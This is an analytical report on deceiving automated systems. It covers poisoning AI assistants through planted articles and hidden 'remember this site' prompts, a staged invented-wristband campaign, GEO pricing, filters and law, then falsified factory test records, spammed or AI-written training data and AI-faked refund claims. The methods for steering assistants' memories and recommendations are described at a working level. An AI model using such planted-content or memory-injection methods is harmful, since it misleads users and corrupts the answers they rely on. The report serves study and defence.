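Microsoft published the study in February 2026. Its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 real businesses. The businesses came from more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipes, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts asked the assistant to remember whole paragraphs of advertising, including product features.

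The companies needed little skill. A free software package called CiteMET supplies ready-made buttons, and similar tools exist as website plugins. Their sellers describe them as a growth hack and promise to help websites "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft's figure of 50 is the number of different prompts used in attempts, not the number of successes. The study does not report how many people clicked, how many memories changed or how many later answers were different. The effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot, where it had added protections. Microsoft sells an assistant and security software, so it has some interest in presenting the threat as common and its own defences as good.

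The count could also be too low. Email traffic contains the links that people send each other, but most readers would see such a button on a web page. Microsoft advises companies to search for links containing words such as "remember" and "trusted source", but that search would miss prompts worded differently.

### The wristband that did not exist

On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, devoted part of its annual consumer rights show to paid placement in AI answers. 环球网 carries the written version by CCTV's finance channel, *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* Reporters watched an industry insider buy the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a shopping site and enter details of an invented smart wristband, the Apollo-9. The wristband's supposed features included "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level" battery life.

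The program wrote more than ten articles, with made-up customer feedback and a made-up score that put the wristband first in its industry. It then logged in to accounts the insider had prepared and published two of the articles. Two hours later, the insider asked an AI assistant what the Apollo-9 was like. The assistant repeated the invented features and recommended the wristband for older users and health enthusiasts. Its source was one of the articles published that morning.

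The insider then used the program to publish eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review" over three days. This time the question was a general request for a smart health wristband, without the product's name. Two assistants placed the Apollo-9 near the top of their recommendations.

The second result matters much more than the first, because to appear in answer to a general question, the wristband had to displace real products that thousands of pages describe. Only the invented articles mentioned the Apollo-9, so an assistant that searched for the name had nothing else to find. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment on English-language services with a similar result. Researchers posted about a concept they had invented, and four AI search tools cited it within a week, but their posts on other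 topics mostly had no effect.

Those articles almost certainly caused the assistants to recommend the wristband, because it existed nowhere else. But the broadcaster did not report how many assistants the insider asked, or how many times, so the success rate is unknown.

### What the service costs

Sellers of GEO often charge by the kind of question a shopper might ask. 宋 and 王 (2026) interviewed nine providers for *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？* and described the usual test of delivery. The provider and client agree on ten questions, and the provider has met the target if the client's brand appears in at least eight of the answers.

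Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that listed companies buy a more expensive version of this service. Before an earnings release, they meet their public relations firms and generative engine optimization (GEO) providers, check how assistants answer investors' likely questions, and plant articles that favour the company's account. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), an independent analysis of the broadcast, gives prices for subscriptions sold on Chinese shopping sites.

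| Service | Price | Promise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One placed article | Tens of yuan (a few dollars) | Publication on a site that assistants read | 环球网 |
| One kind of question, usually by the month | 2,000 to 5,000 yuan ($290 to $720) | Brand appears in 8 of 10 test answers | 宋 and 王 |
| Three-month subscription | 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765) | Varies; one provider guarantees a place in the top three | China Media Project |
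| Earnings coverage, per quarter | About 50,000 yuan ($7,200) | 80% to 90% of investors who ask see the company's version | Caixin Global |

The promises are sales talk, and the eight-in-ten test is easy to pass by luck. Suppose a brand really appears in 60% of answers, and that each answer is independent of the others. The chance of at least eight appearances in ten is then

45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² + 10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 + 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.17

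A provider that runs the test on five days and shows the client only the best result has about a 60% chance of passing (1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.6). The client would learn more if it chose the questions and the day, and if it also ran the same test before the campaign started.

Any effect the articles have is short-lived. Wang, who heads a firm that claims more than 200 clients in its first year, told the broadcaster that assistants change their algorithms every week, so the firm has to keep publishing. A provider told 宋 and 王 that a consumer goods brand might reach the top one day and lose its place to a rival's campaign two days later, and that results for cat food fell especially fast. 宋 and 王 call this a prisoner's dilemma, which researchers also found when they put manipulative text on competing web pages. Li, who runs the company behind the Liqing program, similarly said that "every business loves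 it" but that each would prefer the others to abstain.

### The trade after the broadcast

The business continued after the exposure. In June, Beijing Youth Daily found that the exposure had made more people aware of the trade, and that providers had begun to describe their services differently. Firms that used to offer to influence a model's answers now sold "source management", "cross-model monitoring" and more accurate "brand perception".

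The work had changed little. Wang Dingtao, who follows the trade for a digital culture industry alliance in Beijing, described the usual steps to the newspaper. The provider picks the assistants and the questions that matter to the client, collects material about the company, and places articles on selected sites. It asks the assistants the same questions before and after placing the articles, and considers the job done when the brand appears with the intended description.

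Many customers are small or new brands that cannot afford advertising on large platforms and that assistants would rarely mention unprompted. Makers of health products, cosmetics and functional appliances are especially keen, because margins are high and industry standards are loose. The newspaper also describes a little-known liquor brand that placed articles on small websites claiming it scored higher overall than Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous spirits. Several assistants then listed it among the country's ten leading brands.

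### Smears against carmakers

Some GEO sellers also offer to damage the reputations of a client's rivals. Li told the broadcaster that a company unable to raise its own position could still discredit a competitor. Caixin Global reports that listed companies use such services to suppress bad coverage and to plant harmful claims about competitors.

The best-documented smears had a simpler motive, which was money. Police in Shanghai arrested two people, Liang and Guo, who ran more than 4,000 social media accounts from five computers and three virtual servers, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Their AI rewriting tool produced over 100 articles in five minutes. The pair published about 700,000 articles, which the tool could have written in about 24 days at that speed. The articles drew 80 million views and earned just over 80,000 yuan (about $11,600), an average of 114 views and less than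 two US cents each.

The articles targeted several companies, including Xiaomi, NIO and Volvo, and prosecutors charged the pair with illegal business operations, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests* (2026). Internet Info Agency (2026) reported earlier that the motive was to attract online traffic. Neither account mentions an attempt to change AI assistants' answers.

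Other police cases look similar. In August, China's Ministry of Public Security published 14 cases of false rumours about companies, most of them about cars. According to the police, ten of the offenders wanted attention and followers, and four were venting their anger. Two used AI to make fake crash videos. 杭州网's *官方通报！22人造谣赛力斯被公安查处* (2026) reports that in October, police in Chongqing described three cases of rumours or abuse aimed at the carmaker Seres, one involving false articles mass-produced with AI. By then, police across the country had dealt with 22 people over attacks on the company.

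None of these cases shows that a carmaker paid to bias an assistant against a rival. That may be partly because police can trace a person who posts from a personal account more easily than a client who hires an agency. The false articles could end up in an assistant's answers whether or not their writers intended it.

### Fake reviews, the older market

Fake product reviews serve much the same purpose as planted articles, and economists have measured their effects far better. "The Market for Fake Reviews", a 2022 paper by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, studied private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. The reviewer buys the product and posts a five-star review, then the seller refunds the price and sometimes pays a small commission. Because the purchase is real, the review looks like any other customer's.

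The researchers identified about 1,500 products in these groups and tracked their ratings, reviews and sales ranks on Amazon. Ratings and review counts rose while sellers were recruiting reviewers, but the increase was short-lived. Amazon eventually deleted many of the reviews, but only after more than 100 days on average, which gave sellers plenty of time to profit. The researchers used a brief change in Amazon's deletion policy to separate the effect of the reviews from that of advertising or discounts, and found that the manipulation had a large effect on sales.

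They also tested a common defence of fake reviews, that good new products need them to get noticed. Most of the sellers were apparently promoting poor products. Average ratings fell after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, and the share of one-star reviews rose, particularly for young products. If sellers had mainly been promoting good products, ratings should have held up once real customers arrived.

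Nobody has published a comparable study of GEO. It would need a list of paying clients, a record of assistants' answers before and after each campaign, and the clients' sales. The client list may be the easiest to get, since journalists in China have got providers to describe their work by asking about the service. A seller who wants a fake review has to give away a product and find a willing customer, while a placed article costs a few dollars and requires neither, so a GEO campaign could be profitable even if it raised sales much less.

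### Filters and source rankings

On 17 October 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek opened its search service to outside developers and said the service filters out search spam, GEO manipulation and low-quality AI text. The service gives each result an authority score of up to 4. Mohanadasan (2026) tested it the same day with 110 calls, reported in *I tested DeepSeek’s new search API*. Spam files stored on government and university websites scored 4, while Mohanadasan's own site scored 1.

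The scores seemed to be assigned to websites rather than pages. In 16 searches restricted to particular sites, every page from the same site had the same score. If that holds generally, a spammer who uploads a file to a university's server gains the university's authority. Pages with higher scores tended to rank higher in the results, though other signals could explain part of that.

Mohanadasan works in search marketing and calls the findings preliminary. The test showed that some spam gets through DeepSeek's filter, but it could not measure how much the filter stops, because outsiders do not see the pages it removes. 寻空 (2026) argues in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that some GEO firms make money from gaps in an assistant's judgement, so every improvement in filtering leaves them with less to sell.

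Other companies have taken similar steps. Caixin Global reports that Tencent's assistant Yuanbao uses several layers of filtering and that Alibaba's Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature. Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association told Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek sorts its sources into tiers. He said it puts government sites, registered brand sites and central news media first, uses licensed local and trade media for confirmation, and treats self-published accounts as high-risk.

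Such tiers should help against articles like those about the wristband, which appeared on self-published accounts. But a GEO provider told the newspaper that it already buys space on news websites because assistants give them more weight. It said it uses self-published accounts for material that the news sites reject, or to add volume cheaply. Stricter tiers may therefore make placements more expensive without ending the trade.

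Chinese media experts have asked the government to go further and draw up an official list of approved sources for AI models. Such a list would benefit both news organisations and the state. It could exclude promotions for invented products, such as wristbands, as well as journalism the state dislikes. China Media Project argues that official warnings about "AI poisoning" combine a real danger to consumers with an older campaign to control information, and that the danger can make the campaign look reasonable.

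宋 and 王 note that Chinese assistants tend to recommend products from their owners' shops. Doubao links to Douyin's stores, Yuanbao to products sold through WeChat, and Qwen to Alibaba's sites. A company that earns money this way has a commercial reason to shut out sellers who pay someone else for a recommendation.

### Law and enforcement

Chinese regulators have begun to act, mostly under laws that predate AI assistants. By June the internet regulator had named "AI data poisoning" as a priority in a campaign against misuse of AI. Another campaign, which it announced on 29 May, targeted false AI-generated content about companies, among other abuses.

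A court in Hangzhou ruled that two companies had competed unfairly by running AI writing services that produced fake recommendations for a social media platform. It ordered them to stop and to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,500) in damages, according to OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026). That is about what two listed companies would pay for a single quarter of earnings coverage, so damages on this scale may not deter a large provider.

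Lawyers disagree about how well existing law fits. Zhao Binghao, a professor quoted by Caixin Global, thinks that advertising and competition laws do not clearly address AI-generated content and leave liability and penalties unsettled. 陈 and 朱 (2026), competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that an invented ranking or expert review is already illegal as false advertising or misleading promotion. They say a regulator need not prove that an assistant quoted it or that anyone believed it.

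It is much harder to prove that a company used technical means to disrupt the assistant itself. The regulator has to link the placed articles to a change in the answers, and one screenshot is not enough. 陈 and 朱 suggest repeated tests over time, together with publication logs and records of unusual citations. They would hold a client mainly responsible if it ordered or knowingly tolerated false claims, and the provider responsible if it invented data or knowingly helped. An AI company could be liable for some of what it quotes, but not automatically for all of it.

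Copies can outlast a deleted article, so 陈 and 朱 also recommend further tests after the deletion and say the offender should act to have the copies corrected.

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans writing, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product. It covers AI-written reviews, and the commission can seek civil penalties from companies that knowingly break it. The commission sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. An American seller who copied the wristband campaign would probably break the rule with the invented user review alone. A button that sends an assistant a request to remember a website contains no review, so the commission would have to rely on its general powers against deceptive practices.

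### When GEO is ordinary marketing

There is a good case that some GEO is legitimate. Shoppers benefit when an assistant can find and quote a small manufacturer's accurate, well-organised website, and the manufacturer may have no other way to compete with brands that buy expensive advertising. 陈 and 朱 consider promoting true, checkable information a normal part of competition, even when a company publishes it repeatedly. In ranking experiments, honest rewriting could also improve a product's position.

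Yue Qi, who advises companies to start with their own websites, told 宋 and 王 that the technical work is not difficult, because a company with a basic IT team can make its pages faster and clearer by following public manuals. Shoppers have no reason to object to this advice, although it is partly a sales pitch. Yue works for an AI firm that is developing its own framework for responsible GEO, and the newspaper that published the interview owns the firm.

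This defence fails for the wristband and the liquor ranking because the claims were false or had no basis. The "Summarize with AI" buttons are harder to judge because the objection is to concealment rather than falsehood. A careful reader can see the whole request by holding the pointer over the link, but the label mentions only the summary. Google applies a comparable standard to web search, where it penalises sites that show search engines and users different content in order to manipulate rankings. A button labelled "Summarize this page and remember our site" would meet the objection, but few readers would probably click it.

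Most of the providers that 宋 and 王 encountered take a true article, have AI rewrite it dozens or even thousands of times, and publish the versions on many sites. This is the most common practice and the hardest to judge. Yue regards it as more of an ethical problem than a legal one. 陈 and 朱 agree that volume alone is not illegal, but add that a company can mislead people by selecting and repeating true facts.

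The harm comes from making one source look like many. Suppose a good product is twice as likely as a bad one to get a favourable review. Ten independent favourable reviews would multiply the odds that the product is good by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Ten rewritten copies of one review should only double them. An assistant that treats the copies as independent will greatly overestimate the odds that the product is good, even if every sentence in them is true.

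The same reasoning applies to companies that prepare assistants for their earnings releases. A company that publishes its account of a bad quarter on its own website is doing what investor relations departments have always done. If it pays to have the same account appear on a dozen apparently unrelated sites, an investor who asks an assistant for a balanced view may get an answer drawn from a dozen copies of the company's opinion.

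## Case reports of falsified records in factories and data supply

The best-documented cases of falsified records come from factories where employees changed or invented test results. No learning system appears in the official accounts of these cases. People relied on the false records to make decisions, but a company that trains a model on test certificates today depends on the same kind of document.

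### Altered strength tests at Sapa Profiles

Sapa Profiles, an aluminium company in Oregon, tested its metal by stretching samples until they tore. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results* describes two schemes there. From about 1996 to 2006, a plant manager led employees in changing thousands of failing results by hand, and the altered results went onto certificates for customers. From about 2002 to 2015, the supervisor of the testing laboratory led a similar scheme in the company's computer system.

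The supervisor also told employees to run the testing machines too fast or to cut samples in ways that broke the rules. Automatic recording would not stop this kind of cheating, because the computer would store a real measurement from a test done wrongly.

According to the court documents, employees wanted to hide the metal's uneven quality, avoid scrapping it and raise profits. Their bonuses also depended partly on production.

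Hundreds of customers relied on the certificates. Some of the metal went into joints that were supposed to break apart during launch and release the cover around a satellite. NASA concluded that faulty Sapa metal caused two launches to fail, in 2009 and 2011, at a cost of more than $700 million. The company disputes this, and the settlement did not resolve the question. NASA's director of launch services said the agency cannot retest every component, so it pays suppliers to test and certify some of them.

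In its early inquiries, NASA found that the covers had not separated but could not explain why. A longer technical investigation traced the failures to the metal and brought in criminal investigators. By then the falsification had lasted 19 years. A court sentenced the laboratory supervisor to three years in prison, and the company and its parent agreed to pay $46 million. They also installed equipment that automates the tests.

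### Programs that wrote inspection records at Mitsubishi Electric

Mitsubishi Electric's Nagasaki plant makes air conditioners for trains. A Japanese standard sets the temperatures at which manufacturers must test the units' cooling capacity and power consumption. According to Mitsubishi Electric's *Update on Investigation into Improper Quality Control Practices* (2021), employees instead tested the units at the factory's normal temperature and created programs that produced the inspection records automatically. The practice affected up to 73,986 units and 93 customers. In December, Mitsubishi Electric (2021) added that some test reports contained figures that differed from the measurements, and that employees had reused results from other models.

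The company does not explain how the programs generated the numbers. A model trained to predict cooling performance from such records would learn the programs' rules rather than the behaviour of the air conditioners. It might still do very well in a test, because the same programs would have generated the test data.

The reported motives were mostly about workload. Mitsubishi Electric's *Update on Investigation into Improper Quality Control Practices* (2022), which covers the whole company, found that employees changed or skipped tests to meet delivery dates, or because they lacked the equipment for all the tests in the contract. Some filed false reports when a design could not reliably meet a customer's requirements. Many thought this was acceptable if the products worked.

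Railway operators received these records with their trains' air conditioners. At another Mitsubishi Electric plant, employees showed false diagrams to inspectors from UL, an American product safety certifier, to hide that the plant used materials UL had not approved.

Mitsubishi Electric disclosed the Nagasaki practices on 30 June 2021, and The Japan Times (2021) reported that they might go back more than 30 years. A committee of outside experts then sent questionnaires to 55,302 employees, and 93% replied. From the replies and later interviews, the committee identified 2,362 matters to investigate and confirmed 197 cases of improper practice at the company's 22 sites. It classed 112 as intentional, 62 of them involving managers, and the other 85 as negligence, caused by carelessness or ignorance of the rules.

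### Invented measurements at Kobe Steel

Kobe Steel (2018) admitted that some staff had changed inspection data to make products appear to meet customers' specifications. Staff also invented results for products that nobody had measured. Fortune (2017) reported that about 4% of the aluminium and copper products the company shipped in the year to August 2017 carried false labels.

Kobe Steel blamed a management style that put too much weight on profit. Plants accepted orders they could not reliably fill to specification, and staff put winning orders and meeting deadlines ahead of quality. Staff also assumed they could ship metal outside the specification if it was safe.

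Customers used the metal in cars, aircraft, trains and electrical parts. Kobe Steel first counted 525 affected customers, then another 163 after investigators found more cases. By March 2018 it had completed safety checks for 520 of the first group and 129 of the second.

The company found the falsification when it reviewed the quality of a year's shipments, but some senior people already knew. Two executive officers had learned of it while working at the plants but had not told the head of their division. Another found out in April 2017 and decided to phase out the nonconforming products.

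Kobe Steel's *Key Facts Revealed by the Independent Investigation Committee’s Investigation* (2018) lists the ease of falsifying results as one of three direct causes. The company planned to automate testing and, as far as possible, stop employees from entering data alone. It also planned to abolish the internal standards that plants had used alongside customers' specifications.

### A replacement logbook at Dabur

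In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected a factory in western India where Dabur makes over-the-counter medicines. Managers told the investigator that one production line made only one product. The investigator asked for the line's logbook and, several days later, received one that looked new. The investigator later found the original in the document room, and it listed several other drugs sold in the United States. FDA's warning letter to the company, *Dabur India Limited* (2026), calls the replacement fraudulent. Medical Dialogues' *Bird Droppings, Missing Test Data, Fraudulent Records* dates the replacement to 15 January, the fourth day of the five-day inspection.

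Dabur attributed the false logbook to poor document controls and weak oversight. Medical Dialogues reports that the investigators believed it was meant to hide that several products shared the line. Residue from one drug can contaminate the next on shared equipment, and the FDA found that Dabur had never properly tested its cleaning of one shared line.

The laboratory problems were more serious for later decisions. Dabur had released batches for the American market based on certificates, but it could not produce the underlying test records for some of them. Notebooks listed culture plates, used to check for microbes, as being in incubators when they were not. Dabur said a microbiologist had thrown them away by mistake. Some certificates also disagreed with the original data, although none of the discrepancies hid a failing result.

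Dabur recalled products on 2 June, and the FDA put its drugs on an import alert three days later. According to Medical Dialogues, the company's quality department had not noticed that microbiological tests had produced no out-of-specification result in five years, which was a simple warning sign.

The FDA found similar problems at a Thai drugmaker, as described in GMP Compliance's *Data Integrity Violations at an OTC Manufacturer*. The laboratory manager said that tests had been fabricated, and the company's electronic systems were poorly controlled.

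### Schemes that nobody finds

Falsification can continue for decades before anyone exposes it. Employees at Daihatsu, a subsidiary of Toyota, cheated in the safety tests a carmaker must pass before it can sell a model. The irregularities went back to 1989 and became more frequent from 2014, according to Fortune (2023). Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) lists 174 irregularities in 25 kinds of test, affecting 64 models. The head of the investigating committee blamed the pressure staff were under and said they felt unable to report problems to their superiors, according to CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*.

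In some airbag tests, Daihatsu used a different control unit from the one in its production cars. Every number in the record of such a test could be correct, and the record would still be misleading about the cars on sale.

These cases cannot show how common falsification is, because investigators looked hardest where they already suspected it. Kobe Steel's 4% figure covers one business in one year, and the 197 cases all come from Mitsubishi Electric. Estimating a general rate would require equally thorough investigations at factories chosen at random.

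Undetected cases may also differ from those that are exposed. The Dabur investigator could compare two logbooks with each other and certificates with original data. Such comparisons are harder when an employee invents plausible results without measuring anything, because there is no original data, or tests a specially prepared sample, because the measurement is genuine. Exposed cases are therefore probably clumsier than undetected ones, or so large that too many people knew about them.

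A product with a falsified record can still be sound. Toyota reported that the affected Daihatsu vehicles met the required standards, except for one possible failure in a test of whether doors unlock after a side collision. A model trained only on "pass" and "fail" labels would therefore often have received the right label from a false record, but one trained on the measurements would have learned from false values.

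### How false certificates steer automated inspection

A false certificate can get a bad delivery accepted and also change which deliveries the buyer checks. Suppose a buyer's software inspects every lot until ten certificates in a row are clean, then inspects one lot in five at random. A failing certificate returns the supplier to full inspection. The supplier delivers 1,000 lots, of which 50 are defective, scattered at random. The buyer's own test always detects a defective lot.

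If the supplier falsifies the certificates of defective lots, all 1,000 certificates look clean. The software inspects the first 10 lots and about 198 of the other 990, or about 208 in total. It therefore finds about 10 of the 50 defective lots (50 × 208/1,000), and the other 40 go into production.

| What determines the inspections | Lots inspected | Defective lots found | Defective lots missed |
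|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer inspects every lot | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Falsified certificates | 208 | 10 | 40 |
| Buyer's own test results | About 300 | 15 | 35 |

Basing the schedule on the buyer's own tests helps little. Each time the buyer finds a defective lot, it returns to full inspection, but the chance that the next ten lots are all sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the supplier is soon back on the reduced schedule. The rule would work better if defective lots came in runs, as they might when a machine is badly adjusted.

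Suppose the buyer then trains a model to predict which lots are risky, labeling each lot by its certificate unless the buyer's own test found a defect. Because of the falsified certificates, only 10 lots in 1,000 are labeled "defective", so the supplier's defect rate appears to be 1% instead of 5%.

Using the model could also draw inspections away from the source of the problem. If all 50 defective lots came from the 200 made in an old furnace, that furnace's true defect rate is 25%, but its rate in the labels is 5%. A buyer that inspects only lots with a predicted risk above 10% would stop checking the old furnace, and would then collect no new results to correct the model.

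An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the error, because a model that classified every lot as sound would match 99% of the labels. The errors also all favour the supplier, unlike the randomly changed labels that did limited damage in experiments with handwritten digits.

The buyer can avoid most of this by training only on lots it inspected itself. It would then have about 42 inspected lots from the old furnace, 10 of them defective, which gives roughly the right rate. But it would have to discard the data on nearly four-fifths of the lots.

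### Contractors who produce training data

Suppliers of AI training data have a similar opportunity, and their customers are certainly training learning systems. Contractors who write example answers, rate chatbots' replies or label images can submit careless or copied work for the same pay.

Scale AI, a large supplier of such data, ran a programme called Bulba Experts, in which experts in relevant subjects were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. Futurism reports that internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. show that contractors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by a GPT model, and Scale AI still paid many of the people who submitted it.

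How much of this reached Google is disputed. Scale AI told Inc. that the account contained many inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025). If the safeguards worked, the contractors defrauded Scale AI but did not affect Google's models.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI in their work. They were supposed to assess users' prompts and chatbots' responses themselves (Scottish Legal News, *And finally… slop to it*). The agencies that check for such shortcuts manage more than 10,000 contractors, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). The number dismissed would not include those who used AI without getting caught.

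The person doing the work may not be the one the supplier approved. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found social media groups in which people buy and sell accounts on AI-training platforms, including Scale AI's Outlier. Someone who buys several accounts could submit the same judgement under several names.

The best measured rates of falsification come from academic research in which scientists hire people online to write answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers this way, 44 had noticed some that were machine-written. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers missed them.

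Those figures are for researchers. For workers, Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% used language models to produce text. In a 2025 study, 34% of participants recruited through the website Prolific admitted to using them to answer open-ended questions. Contractors for an AI company may have different pay, tasks and supervision, so their rate could be higher or lower.

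The researchers mostly relied on weak clues, such as an AI-like style or an unusually fast answer. Only five of the 44 used automatic detectors, which are unreliable. Most removed the suspicious answers, but six kept them in the data without marking them. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey, which the instructions did not forbid.

A language model may answer a factual question better than a tired contractor. But machine-written work is a problem when the developer is paying for independent human judgement, because people who consult the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

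Suppose three contractors each mark an image "sound" or "cracked", and the developer uses the majority's answer. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of cases. If two of them copy the answer of a single chatbot that is also wrong 10% of the time, they always outvote the third, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Yet the share of images on which all three agree rises from 73% to 82%. A developer that used agreement as a measure of quality would think that the labels had improved.

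### Employees acting alone

An employee who controls a record may need no accomplices to falsify it. At a steel foundry in Tacoma, Washington, the director of metallurgy falsified strength and toughness tests for 32 years. The US Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports more than 240 affected batches, about half of the foundry's castings for the US Navy. These castings went into 30 submarines.

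The department mentions no bonus or payment. The judge called the fraud "a crime of pride and ego" and thought the director believed she knew better than the people who set the standards. The Navy relied on the results when it accepted the steel, and later spent nearly $14 million assessing the parts and the risk to the submarines. Court filings contain no evidence that managers at Bradken, which bought the foundry in 2008, knew about the fraud before May 2017, when a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards. The case involved no learning system, but a model trained on the foundry's archive would have learned from three decades of test results shaped by one person's opinions about which failures mattered.

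ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously disrupting the training of an AI model in a research project. It said its commercial products were unaffected and that reports of more than $10 million in damage were exaggerated. Reuters reported the following month that ByteDance was suing the former intern for about $1.1 million, alleging deliberate interference with its training systems. The company did not identify any private gain, so the case may be closer to sabotage than to the falsified tests, which helped employees ship products or avoid extra work.

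## Case reports of customers deceiving automated service

A customer who claims a refund supplies most of the evidence for the decision. The customer can fake a photograph of a torn sheet with only a phone, whereas falsifying a strength test requires a job in the laboratory. Faking the photograph is input manipulation, unless the operator later trains a model on the claim.

### How a refund system decides

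An online shop usually asks a customer who reports damage for a photograph and a short description, then checks the delivery record and the customer's account history. Practical Ecommerce describes an employee doing this, though software can do it too. An automated system might immediately approve a claim under $50 if the photograph shows the right product with visible damage and the account has few earlier refunds, and send all other claims to a person.

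Shops often rely on pictures instead of asking for cheap or perishable goods back, because shipping and inspecting the goods would cost more than they are worth. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) points out that banks also accept images of checks, employers reimburse photographed receipts, and insurers pay for damage they have seen only in photographs.

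A photograph is useful evidence only if honest customers can supply it more easily than dishonest ones. Suppose a shop receives 900 honest claims and 100 false ones, and 95% of the honest customers but only 10% of the dishonest ones can send a convincing picture. The shop approves 855 honest claims and 10 false ones. If image generators raise that 10% to 90%, the shop approves 90 false claims and rejects only 10, while still rejecting 45 honest ones. More people would probably also try to cheat if fakes were easier to make.

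Descriptions are also easy to fake. In Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026), J. Bennett of the fraud-prevention company Signifyd says that fraudsters use language models to write waves of angry messages, worded to make customer service give in. An account history is harder to fake because building one takes real purchases over time. But new customers have no history, so a system that relies on it will treat honest ones as suspicious.

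### Dead crabs and torn sheets

In November 2025 a shopper in southern China bought eight live crabs online and claimed the next day that six had arrived dead. The seller, surnamed Gao, looked at the photos and videos and refunded 195 yuan ($27). *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim* (Li, 2025) reports that Gao later noticed that the crabs' legs were oddly stiff and upright, and that one video showed two males and four females while another showed three of each. Gao had shipped four males and four females, so either video could have been real, but they could not both be.

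After posting a video about the case, Gao received a privacy complaint and threatening messages from strangers. Police in Guangzhou later confirmed that the buyer had used a phone to make a synthetic video. They detained the buyer for eight days, and Gao got the money back. A person approved the refund, so the case shows how weak the evidence was rather than a failure of an automated system.

Boll & Branch, an American bedding company, normally ships a replacement as soon as a customer sends a photo of a defect. In February 2026 a shopper sent pictures of torn sheets. The chief executive, Scott Tannen, saw that the cotton had not frayed as cotton does, and one image carried an AI watermark. Staff asked the shopper to show the damage on a video call and got no reply. According to Modern Retail, a search of recent tickets then found a handful of similar images.

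A customer of Bogg Bag, which makes plastic totes, complained of twisted straps. After staff explained how to straighten them, the customer reported a rip and sent the same photograph again with a rip added. The added rip did not look like a tear in that material. Bogg sees such cases a couple of times a month.

In all three cases, someone who knew the product spotted the fake. Software that only checks whether a picture shows damage might have approved all three fakes. The attempts were also clumsy, and Tannen concedes that some others probably succeeded. *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026), a short AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, lists similar fraud on Vinted, Amazon and Fnac.

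Sellers can fake evidence of damage too. *AI reviews are the latest threat to online sellers* recounts a Guardian report about an Airbnb host who used AI-generated images to accuse a guest of damaging an apartment.

### Insurance claims, expense receipts and figures on scale

Motor insurers let customers file claims by phone, and Milliman's *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud* warns that criminals can submit convincing photos and police reports of crashes that never happened. Modern Retail describes a claim at Order Protection, which insures parcels. A customer sent pictures and said that sneakers worth more than $600 had arrived scuffed and stained. When asked for a video, the customer said there had been glass in the box and the shoes were already in the trash, which is suspicious but does not prove fraud.

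Most figures on the scale of this fraud come from companies that sell fraud detection or claims software. AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, provided the number in FOX Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts*. Claims Journal (2024) reports a British survey by Sprout.ai, an automation company. The data company Verisk surveyed 1,000 American consumers and 300 insurance claims professionals for its *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026), and uses the results to advertise its image-checking service in *The democratization of fraud*. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Consumer Willingness to Edit Claim Images* (2026) gives more of the consumers' answers.

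| Figure | What it counts | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | AI-generated receipts, as a share of fraudulent documents submitted to employers in one month of 2025 | AppZen |
| 19% | British claims handlers who believe that one claim in four has fake supporting documents | Sprout.ai |
| 99% | American insurers who have ever come across manipulated documents | Verisk |
| 13% | American consumers who find it acceptable to create a photo of damage that never occurred | Verisk |
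| 14% | Retail returns considered fraudulent for any reason, with or without AI | National Retail Federation and Happy Returns, a returns company |

None of these figures measures the share of claims that contain a fabricated image. If one receipt in 200 were fraudulent, AppZen's 14% would amount to 7 receipts in 10,000. The 14% also depends on which forgeries somebody caught. Sprout.ai counted suspected cases, and Verisk's 13% measures what people consider acceptable, which may differ from what they do.

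The 99% sounds the most alarming but says the least. Suppose only one claim in 500 contains a manipulated document, and a manager's team handles 2,500 claims. The chance that the team receives at least one is

1 − 0.998²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

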